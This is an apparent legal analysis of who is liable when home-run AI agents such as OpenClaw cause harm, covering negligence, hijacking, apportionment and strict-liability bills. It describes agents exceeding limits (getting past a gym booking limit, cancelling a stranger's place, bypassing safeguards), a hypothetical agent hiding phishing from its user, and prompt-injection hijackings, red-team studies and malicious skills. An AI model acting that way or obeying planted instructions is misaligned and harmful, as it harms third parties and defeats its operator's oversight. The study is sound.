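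By analogy, an operator has to be as careful as a reasonably competent person setting up this kind of software at home. If Dana installed her agent in one evening by following a video, she can't defend herself by saying that the video didn't mention security. English law similarly requires learner drivers to meet the standard of a competent driver from their first lesson. A sensible amateur also leaves some jobs to experts. Most would call an electrician to replace a fuse box, and giving an agent free use of the command line on a computer full of passwords may be another job that amateurs shouldn't attempt.

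Experts must take more care than other people. Under the Restatement, a court takes into account any unusual skill or knowledge the defendant has, and Bird was head of AI at a software company. Herbosch likewise argues that the standard should rise with how well informed the deployer is. It would come close to strict liability for a simple tool whose limits the deployer fully understands, but would be lower for a system as complex as a driverless car, since hardly anyone can make a fully informed decision to rely on one. A general-purpose agent seems closer to the driverless car in complexity.

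In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that technology companies pass liability on to deployers who are often badly placed to identify risks or prevent harm. This is a good reason not to expect hobbyists to understand how a model behaves, but it is a weaker excuse for the permissions they give it, because they choose those themselves.

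The standard also changes as people learn about the dangers. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic that had become contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Nobody knew that this could happen, and in 1954 the Court of Appeal refused to judge the hospital by what doctors had learned since. A court would similarly have to judge Bird by what a reasonable operator knew in April 2026.

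Someone who sets up an agent now has had more warning. The gym story was widely reported in August, and the Australian Signals Directorate has advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Publicity mostly shows that something can happen and gives little indication of how often, so it doesn't supply the probability in Hand's formula. But it makes it much harder for an operator to claim he never thought of the danger.

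There is no settled practice to measure hobbyists against. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that norms of reasonable safety practice are still emerging even for AI companies, although the law professor Ryan Calo argues in the article that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls. Many hobbyists have only a forum and a set-up guide to rely on, without the security teams and industry standards that companies have.

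### Connecting the lapse to the harm

A careless operator is liable only for harm that the carelessness caused. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without it, and the claimant has to show that the answer is more likely than not to be no. If Dana should have required approval for bulk email, the test is easy to satisfy, because the 20,000 messages would have sat waiting until she woke up. If her only lapse was failing to install an update, and the update would have done nothing about instructions planted on a web page, then the lapse caused none of the losses. (Whether the hijacker's crime breaks the link is a separate question.)

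Bird could argue that an approval step would have made no difference because he would have said yes. That might defeat a claim based on the missing step, but he would have to admit that he would have knowingly removed a stranger from the list.

Fault is hard to prove in practice because the records of what the agent did and how the operator set it up are usually on the operator's own computer. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The inference is weaker in Dana's case, because a careful operator's agent can also be hijacked. Herbosch suggests that deployers who don't monitor their agents may struggle to show they were diligent, which gives operators a reason to keep logs. The European Union proposed a directive to ease the claimant's burden of proof but later dropped it.

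### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Matthias's responsibility gap is also an objection to using negligence at all. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to the users of agents, who "cannot predict how the agent will act, even though they prompted it". Krook is writing about criminal law, where guilt often depends on what the defendant intended or knew. Herbosch's answer to the objection is that negligence requires only a foreseeable category of harm. Krook attributes agents' departures from their instructions to misalignment, prompt injection, hallucinations and errors, and an operator who knows about these causes can foresee much of what might go wrong.

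Overreach was also a known problem long before OpenClaw. Herbosch mentions the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dust so it can collect it again.

A weak point in Herbosch's argument, though, is its assumption that current AI is limited to specific tasks, which makes the possible harms, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, easy to identify. Herbosch accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous, but a home agent with a browser, an inbox and a command line already has no such limit. If the category of harm is described broadly enough ("the agent might do something bad"), everything becomes foreseeable and the requirement no longer protects anyone.

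Foreseeability may be better judged by the agent's permissions. Someone who gives an agent an email account can foresee harmful emails, and someone who connects it to a booking system can foresee harmful changes to bookings. On that approach, the operator could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred in the gym cancellation, though not the flaw that allowed it. It would be harder to foresee that an agent given access to a code repository would publish an attack on a volunteer, unless the operator had also given it somewhere to publish.

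The UKJT takes a similar position on the principle. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Whittaker's summary uses the stronger "likely" instead of "could". When discussing false statements by chatbots, the UKJT suggests looking for the careless human decision that permitted the output instead of judging the output itself. For a hobbyist, that decision will often be a permission granted months earlier.

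A more serious objection is that care cannot remove the risk. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* argues that if agents still endanger third parties when used with reasonable care, AI companies and users have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Negligence law has never required people to remove all risk, and people accept this about driving. But the objection is right that victims bear the losses that remain. In the example above, an operator who approves every irreversible action still leaves a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. A thousand such operators would cause about ten of these losses a year, or $500,000 in total, and the victims would recover nothing from them because they had all taken reasonable care.

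## When a third party hijacks the agent

Dana's agent sent emails that deceived twelve people, but a criminal wrote the instructions behind them. Even if Dana was careless and more care would have prevented the fraud, she can argue that someone else decided to commit it. Courts once accepted this defense almost automatically, because they saw a deliberate crime as a new cause that freed anyone who had merely made it possible from liability. Many courts now reject the defense when the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against.

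### Keys left in the car

Under the American test, set out in section 34 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, a defendant remains liable for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful, even if someone else's later act also caused it. For example, a hotel clerk who gives a guest's key to a stranger is careless because the stranger may rob the guest, so the clerk is still liable if the stranger does.

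Suppose Dana left her agent's control panel open to the internet without a password. This was careless because somebody might take over the agent, so she can't treat the takeover as a surprise. If instead her only lapse was letting the agent reorganise her files without a backup, she was careless because she might lose the files, and a stranger's phishing campaign is unrelated to that risk.

The closest precedents involve drivers who left their keys in the car. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition, violating a local traffic rule. A thief took it and ran somebody over, and a federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. California's Supreme Court rejected liability in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), reasoning that a car owner who makes theft easier has no particular reason to expect the thief to drive badly. A year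 later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court allowed a claim over an unlocked bulldozer that some young men had started and couldn't stop. It ran off a mesa, across a freeway and through a house.

Like the bulldozer, an agent with an email account and command-line access can do great damage in the wrong hands. The reasoning in *Richards* also fits agents poorly. Most car thieves want the car and would rather not hit anyone, but a hijacker often takes over an agent to use it against other people.

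English courts are more reluctant to hold the careless owner liable. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus at the roadside with the key in it, and a thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. The court held that the company was not liable. All these cases also involved injured people or damaged property. The twelve lost only money, so they would still have to overcome the rule against claims for purely economic loss.

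### Negligent enablement

Kenneally asked in *Stepping on the Digital Scale* (2001) whether the owner of an insecure computer is a victim or a "liable-cause". An operator can be both. Under the theory of negligent enablement, someone who carelessly makes a cybercrime possible has to compensate its victims. The law professor Michael Rustad and the sociologist Thomas Koenig proposed this theory in 2005, mainly with software makers in mind. Their 2007 paper, *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches*, applied it to companies that hold sensitive personal data.

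They would weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk, which they split into the probability that someone gets the data and the probability that this person misuses it. A burglar who takes a laptop probably wants the laptop rather than its data, but a gang that breaks into a company's website will probably use the card numbers. For an agent, the two probabilities are the chance that an outsider takes control and the chance that the outsider then harms other people. If the first is 2% a year and the second is 50%, the operator has to guard against a 1% annual risk of harm to other people.

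The theory has never had much success in court. Rustad and Koenig themselves called the obstacles facing individual victims of data theft "insurmountable" as the law stood. Those obstacles were the economic loss rule, the requirement of a present injury and the absence of a duty to secure data. *The Internet User's Duty of Care* (Bick, 2015) nevertheless states as existing law that ordinary internet users are liable when they fail to take reasonable security measures. This greatly overstates the law, and victims have rarely even sued the owners of infected computers.

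Causation is another obstacle. The cryptocurrency investor Michael Terpin sued AT&T after hackers took over his phone and stole $24 million. As the lawyer Robert Schwinger recounts, Terpin's negligence claim failed in 2019 because he had not adequately alleged causation. Terpin was at least AT&T's customer and knew which company to sue, while a phishing victim first has to trace the email to Dana.

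The theory also suits companies better than hobbyists. A company that collects customers' data profits from it, and the customers can't inspect the company's security. Dana earned nothing from the twelve. But unlike a company's customers, the twelve had no choice about dealing with Dana.

The best argument for the theory is that hijackers rarely pay. An article from the Cato Institute on the liability of internet service providers makes a similar point about a retailer and its delivery driver. If only the driver is liable for accidents, the retailer can leave the damages to someone who can't pay them, and victims can in effect recover only what the driver has. This supports holding liable whoever can both prevent the harm and pay for it. Dana could perhaps have prevented it, but a model provider is much better able to pay. But making the provider liable would also give it a reason to watch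 closely what private people do with their agents.

### How often hijackings succeed

Whether a hijacking was foreseeable depends partly on how hard it is to carry out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results of a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. An attack normally counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

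A home operator's risk on a typical web page is lower than those odds, because most pages contain no attack and real attackers usually can't see the conversation so far, as the participants could. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

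Newer models are harder to hijack. The Decoder reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's claim of near-immunity covers its own software, so an operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get the same protection.

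Other models do much worse. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates of 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on AI-written compliance documents, which succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small models whose weights anyone can download, compared with 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. People can run such small models at home, so an operator who chooses one to keep data private may be making the agent easier to hijack.

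How easily an agent can be hijacked also depends on its framework. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested attacks on the files that hold an agent's memory, skills and standing instructions. The average success rate was above 60% on OpenClaw and above 20% on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On two older benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failure rates of 1% or less. A good score for the model alone may therefore lead an operator to underestimate the risk.

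It would be harsh to expect hobbyists to know all this. According to a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

### Agents that obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested something closer to a home set-up. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Bird's agent.

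The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked plainly harmful. One sent a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them, to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. One agent caught an impostor in a chat channel but accepted the same impostor in a new private channel, where it deleted its own files and handed over administrative access. One researcher gained lasting influence over an agent through a shared document that the agent had agreed to follow and the researcher could still edit.

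The agents resisted other attacks, including a request to help forge emails. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate failure rates. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives some figures for similar failures. OpenClaw kept the user's trust in 74% of runs that contained a trap, compared with 94% for an agent called Fo, though some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools.

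If an agent's control panel is exposed online, a hijacker can take over the agent without tricking the model. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly wrote on X, in a post that Krebs on Security quoted, that a cursory search had found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels. Anyone who opened one could read the agent's passwords, impersonate its operator and change what the operator saw. The true number was probably higher.

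A third party can also hijack an agent through a malicious skill. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory. The second most downloaded skill there lets agents find and add more skills by themselves. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as video downloaders and stole data from Apple computers.

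These figures make it difficult for anyone who has read about OpenClaw's security to call a hijacking unforeseeable, though they don't measure how likely a particular home agent is to be hijacked in a given year.

### The well-kept agent and the unpatched one

An operator who foresaw a hijacking is liable for the harm only if they also failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented it. This is much easier to show when the hijacker used a published flaw.

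By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 flaws in OpenClaw, according to IMDA. More than ten were critical, meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control. The developers had fixed many of them. Once a flaw and its fix are public, attackers know where to look, and the operator can usually install the fix in a few minutes. An operator who leaves a critical flaw unfixed for two months is almost as careless as a driver who leaves the keys in the car. If the hijacker used that flaw, causation is also simple, because the update would have kept the hijacker out.

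A few days' delay in updating is different, because OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates in about five months, and few hobbyists could check each one the day it came out. Updates can also carry an attack. The malicious Cline update installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent, and it would be unreasonable to treat those owners as careless operators.

Prompt injection has no comparable fix. Suppose Dana had kept her software current, chosen a resistant model and installed no unknown skills, and a web page had still hijacked her agent. Failing to solve prompt injection wouldn't make her careless, because the model provider hasn't solved it either.

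She could still have limited what a fooled agent was able to do. Hers sent 20,000 emails in one night, which a hobby is unlikely to require. Twelve recipients lost money, so at the same rate a limit of 100 emails would have reduced the expected number of victims to 0.06 and the expected loss to $300. An operator who knows that prompt injection sometimes works and sets no limit has left out an easy precaution, even if everything else is in order.

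### Dividing a $60,000 loss

Several people may have contributed to the twelve victims' loss. The hijacker meant to cause it and deserves most of the blame. Dana's share depends on what she neglected, and the framework author's share depends on how safe the program was as released. IMDA calls OpenClaw's settings "permissive by default", which counts against the author, but if Dana ignored a fix the author had already published, she deserves much of that blame instead. A model provider might deserve a share if it knew that its model was unusually easy to hijack and told nobody.

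Legislators have done little to settle the matter. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would impose duties on companies that provide shopping agents. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm expects prompt injection to lead to disputes over such losses.

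Suppose a court allows the twelve to claim for purely economic loss and finds that Dana was careless. It assigns 70% of the responsibility ($42,000) to the hijacker, who is never found, 20% ($12,000) to Dana and 10% ($6,000) to the framework author.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only their own share. The twelve collect $12,000 from Dana and $6,000 from the author, so they recover $18,000 and bear the other $42,000. On average, each gets back $1,500 of the $5,000 they lost. Under joint and several liability, the twelve can collect the whole $60,000 from any liable defendant, who can ask the others to contribute. If they collect it from Dana, she can recover $6,000 from the author but has no way to collect the hijacker's $42,000.

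American states differ on which rule applies, and many use a mixture. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as these, but not for pain and suffering. English law generally makes wrongdoers who cause the same damage jointly liable.

Under section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment, someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. Dana would owe 90%, or $54,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The twelve could collect the remaining $6,000 from the author. If the author had also failed to protect them from that specific risk, the twelve could pursue either defendant for the hijacker's share, but could not collect it twice.

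| Rule, if nobody finds the hijacker | Dana finally pays | Framework author finally pays | The twelve collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Several liability, with section 14 applied to Dana | $54,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, claimed from Dana | $54,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the hijacker's share split between the others | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

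Section 14 is a problem for Dana's lawyer. To hold Dana liable despite the hijacker's crime, the twelve have to show that the risk of hijacking is what made her conduct careless. If they show that, they have also shown most of what they need to bring her under section 14.

Courts don't all follow the Restatement here. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park, and Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses he sued reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the attacker. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed an insurer to do this in *Slack v. Farmers* (2000), where the insurer had sent a claimant to a chiropractor who assaulted her.

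Under several liability, the twelve bear 70% of the loss despite having no responsibility for it. This supports section 14, even though it seems unfair that someone with 20% of the responsibility should pay 90% of the loss. The case for section 14 is stronger when the defendant is a business that can spread the cost over its customers. A hobbyist may be unable to pay $54,000, in which case the twelve won't get it under any rule.

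The twelve may also have trouble recovering the author's $6,000. Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that developers in the United States usually owe nothing in tort when their faulty code costs other people money. If the author owes nothing, a court using several liability might leave the twelve with as little as $12,000.

Victims can also lose part of a claim through their own carelessness. If the clinic had neglected its security and a court assigned it 25% of the responsibility for its $8,000 loss, it could recover at most $6,000. But this reduction applies only if the poor security contributed to the loss. The clinic spent the money investigating what the agent had done, and might have spent as much even with excellent security.

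### Acting with AI

The shares in this example are invented, and a real court would have little to guide it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a method based on the agent's log, the record of its instructions and actions. The court would classify the particular step that caused the harm by checking four things:

- whether a human had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step;
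- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party.

If the chain is intact, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Because the agent chose how to pursue the user's goal, the user is liable for its methods only if the user controlled or knowingly approved them. Otherwise, the developer or deployer should be responsible for letting the agent act without asking. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept.

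If no chain connects the goal to the step, Yao calls the step "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee abandoning the job for private purposes. The user's vicarious liability ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. (When the user directs every step, the agent is only a tool and ordinary product law applies.)

In the gym case, the classification may depend on when the agent cancelled the stranger's place. If Bird had already asked about moving to the top of the waitlist, the cancellation followed fairly directly from his question. He would not be liable for the method unless he had approved it, though knowing that the agent had got past the booking limit could count against him. If the agent cancelled the place before he asked, it was testing the software for a purpose he had not given it, which looks like drift. Either way, most of the liability moves away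 from Bird because the agent affected a third party without asking.

It is less clear who is liable. Yao often writes of "the developer or deployer" as if one company both built the agent and controlled its settings. Bird's agent used Steinberger's software framework, Anthropic's model and permissions granted by Bird, who was its deployer in the ordinary sense. Yao's legal framework gives courts no way to divide responsibility among the three.

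The test works worse for Dana. Yao doesn't discuss hijacking by outsiders, and no chain connects the 20,000 phishing emails to anything Dana wanted, so the test classifies them as drift. The developer would then be strictly liable and Dana would no longer be vicariously liable, even if she had left the control panel open without a password. She could still be liable for her own negligence, but the classification would leave out the most important fact, that a criminal was giving the orders. A court would do better to look first for outside instructions in the log, and then ask who could reasonably have kept them out or limited the damage.

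That requires a log. If the records are missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. IMDA warns that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart. Dana controls that computer, so a court following Yao could hold the missing records against her, though she may never have heard of the default setting.

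## Liability without fault

If Dana was careful and her agent was still hijacked, a negligence claim against her fails, and the victims bear the loss unless the hijacker is found. Strict liability, which applies regardless of how much care the defendant took, would let the victims recover from Dana without proving she was careless. They would still have to show that she caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

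### The case for making operators pay

Someone who wants operators to be strictly liable could argue:

1. An operator chooses to expose strangers to a risk, and the strangers have no say in it.
2. The operator takes the benefit.
3. Reasonable care cannot remove the risk.
4. Victims often cannot prove that the operator was careless.
5. People who expose strangers to such a risk for their own benefit should pay for the harm, even if nobody can show they were careless.
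6. So operators should pay for the harm their agents cause.

Dana chose to run an agent, but she didn't choose the weakness that makes models follow instructions on web pages, and no provider could have sold her a model entirely free of it. That is a good reason for the provider to share the cost, but a weaker reason to leave the cost with the twelve people who lost money, since they had no choice in the matter.

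The operator doesn't get all the benefit either. The provider earns a fee, and some hobbyists' agents repair free software that thousands of people use. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence accounts better than strict liability for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. People who have to pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit may give up a worthwhile activity. Ramakrishnan is defending negligence for companies that develop models, whose work could bring very large benefits to outsiders. The argument is weak for Bird's agent, because nearly all the benefit of a gym booking goes to the person who gets the place.

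A careful operator can remove most of the risk by removing permissions. An agent that can read a calendar but can't send, spend or delete anything is unlikely to hurt a stranger. The third premise is therefore plausible only for agents with broad permissions. Even for those agents, almost everything people do carries some risk that care can't remove, and the law usually leaves the victims to bear the resulting losses.

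The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is a mistake when the activity itself may not be worth its risks. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability, drivers would have to weigh those questions, because they would pay for the harm even if they had driven carefully.

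In the earlier example of an approval step, approving every irreversible action cost the operator $600 a year and left a 1% chance of $50,000 in property damage, or $500 a year on average. Suppose the agent is worth $800 a year to its operator. Under negligence, a careful operator pays only the $600 and comes out $200 ahead, but strangers lose $500 on average, for a combined loss of $300. Under strict liability, the operator expects to pay $1,100 for something worth $800, and so stops running the agent.

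But this works only if the operator can pay. Someone with $5,000 in savings can't lose much more than that, whatever a court awards. Skipping approval gives this person a 3% chance of losing $5,000, an average loss of $150 a year, while approval costs $600. Strict liability would therefore give this operator no financial reason to take the precaution or to give up the agent. Compulsory insurance could help.

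Fault is hard to prove because the logs are usually on the operator's own computer, but courts could deal with this less drastically than by imposing liability without fault. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for developers, under which a claim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime. The same inference would be harder to justify against Dana, who didn't build the model. Neither approach helps a victim who can't find out whose agent it was.

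The fifth premise is also doubtful. Driving fits the first four fairly well, but courts in England and most of the United States still require an injured pedestrian to prove that the driver was at fault. Anyone who accepts the argument for agents has to explain how agents differ from cars. The common law's rules on animals and on unusually dangerous activities offer two models for that explanation.

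### Tigers and dogs

If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses this as one example to introduce strict liability. Under the Restatement, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The owner of a dog or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind. People call this the one-bite rule, although a serious attempt to bite may be enough warning. Many American states have replaced this rule with statutes that make a dog's owner liable for the first bite too.

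If the law treats agents like tigers, an operator is liable for the first incident even without negligence. If it treats them like dogs, the first victim has to prove negligence, but the second usually doesn't, provided that the first incident gave warning of the same sort of behaviour.

The agent that turned off the heating in a freeze flooded the flat below. Under the dog model, the neighbour has to prove that the operator was careless the first time. If the operator leaves the agent in charge and the pipes burst again the next winter, the neighbour can recover damages without proving carelessness. In practice the rule adds little, because anyone who leaves the same agent in charge after a flood is probably negligent anyway. It would matter more if the operator had set a sensible minimum temperature after the first flood and the agent had found a way round it.

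In the gym case, the agent's getting past the booking limit was a warning sign, rather like a dog's growl. Bird had notice of a dangerous habit only if he knew about this before the agent cancelled the stranger's place, rather than learning of both at once. The stranger would have no claim either way, because losing a place on a waitlist isn't physical harm.

It is also unclear whether an agent's dangerous tendencies should be judged from its own behaviour or from that of every agent using the same model. A dog's bad temper is particular to that dog, but Bird's agent used the same model as many others, so its behaviour was evidence about all of them. Publicity about one incident might give every operator of that model reason to know of the danger. Yet a tendency that every copy shares isn't unusual for its kind, which makes the whole group look more like a dangerous species, such as tigers.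 An operator can also switch to a different model in a minute, which is like replacing the dog with another of the same name.

### Dynamite and washbasins

The other model covers activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Someone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes.

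Strict liability does not depend on how many accidents have already happened. If it covered running a home agent, the operator would pay for the first accident as well as the second. Otherwise, repeated accidents would not make the operator strictly liable, though they might be evidence that the risk was greater than a court had supposed.

Most home agents would fail the test, because they send messages and change records, which seldom injures anyone. An agent that controls a gas boiler is more likely to pass. The requirement of uncommon use will also become harder to meet as more people run agents. Liability would then shrink as the number of victims grows, which seems perverse. The rationale is that when nearly everyone takes part in an activity, such as driving, people expose one another to roughly the same danger and get roughly the same benefit. This doesn't yet hold for agents, since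 many of the people an agent could harm have never run one.

*Rickards v Lothian* (1913) suggests how older English authority would treat a hijacking. Somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor of a Melbourne building and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock below. The Privy Council in London held that the defendant, who controlled the building, was not strictly liable, because plumbing was an ordinary use of a building and a stranger had caused the flood maliciously. Dana's hijacker is in much the same position as that stranger.

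*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could treat training and deploying AI with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous. If "deploying" includes running an agent at home, Dana would be covered too. But the twelve and the clinic would still need a new statute to hold her strictly liable, because their losses were purely financial and section 20 doesn't cover such losses.

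### Making the developer pay

The Trump administration favours liability law over new safety rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent does damage, and it remains unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

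Weil would put strict liability mainly on developers. Customers harmed by a bad product can take their business elsewhere, but strangers can't, so a developer that doesn't pay for harm to strangers will spend too little on preventing it. Developers also usually have more money than operators and can take precautions that operators can't, such as changing a model's architecture or testing it before release.

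One of Weil's examples resembles Dana's case but has no hijacker. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails. It hides this, so even a careful user would not find out. The victims then have to prove that the developer neglected some specific precaution, which may be impossible.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill that takes the same approach as one Weil helped design, would fill this gap. A developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer would not be liable if the user, or anyone who had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. A committee recommended holding the bill for further study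 on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50.

The Rhode Island bill's exception for intended harm answers much of Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to strict liability for developers. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough from it to rob a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay merely for releasing the model would be implausible, and the bill wouldn't do so.

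The exception for negligence could leave Dana's twelve victims better off if she was careful than if she was careless. They might recover their $60,000 from the model's developer if she was careful, but her carelessness could let the developer escape strict liability. The victims would then have only a negligence claim against Dana, which probably fails because they lost only money. A court could avoid this result by holding that Dana was not negligent in the full legal sense because she owed them no duty. The developer could also try to escape strict liability by arguing that the hijacker was the "user" that night and intended the fraud.

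US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft is aimed at developers, so it should not create new liability for a hobbyist who only runs an agent. Whether it covers a hobbyist who retrains a model would depend on how it defines "developer."

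The clearest protection for hobbyists is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would impose strict liability only on developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, far more than any hobbyist could use. Deployers, end users and people who build a model into an agent would be exempt, though they could still be liable under other laws. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would be responsible for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions.

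The bill would also not help Dana's victims, because it covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Smaller losses can add up to that total, but if each careful operator has a 1% annual chance of causing $50,000 in damage, it would take about two million operators running agents on the same model for the average yearly damage to reach $1 billion. A separate product liability bill from the same organisation is less favourable to users. It would allow courts to hold deployers jointly liable with developers, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026).

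None of this gives operators much reason to be careful, and some proposals would remove what reason they have. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson (2026) proposes protecting end users from negligence claims, leaving them liable only for reckless or intentional wrongs. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes something an AI made up. The blogger is easy to sympathise with and may not even know that AI was involved, but an operator who gives an agent standing access to email and the command line knows much more and can do more to prevent harm. By contrast, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

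### When an operator becomes a developer

Laws aimed at developers and manufacturers can also apply to users who change a product, and operators often change their agents. They add skills and edit the personality file, a text file that describes the agent's character and contains standing instructions. A few fine-tune an open model, which means changing its weights by training it further on their own data.

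The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, expressly includes personal use in its definition of "deployer". A deployer would be liable as a developer if they made a "substantial modification" to the system or intentionally misused it. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or intended use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Using the system as its developer intended would not meet either condition for liability as a developer.

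Editing a personality file would rarely meet this test, because the framework's author provides the file for people to edit. But an operator who tells the agent to harass its critics has probably misused it intentionally. Adding a skill would not normally meet the test either, since frameworks are designed to accept skills. But a skill that turns a calendar assistant into a tool for probing other people's servers might count as a substantial modification, particularly from the model provider's point of view.

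Whether fine-tuning counts depends largely on what the model's developer invited people to do. A company that publishes weights and encourages people to adapt them has anticipated ordinary fine-tuning. If a hobbyist trains the model to stop refusing criminal requests, and the licence forbids this, the change is much more likely to count. Strict liability would still fit awkwardly because, under the bill, it depends on whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and the hobbyist has neither sold nor distributed it. A claim for negligent design would fit better.

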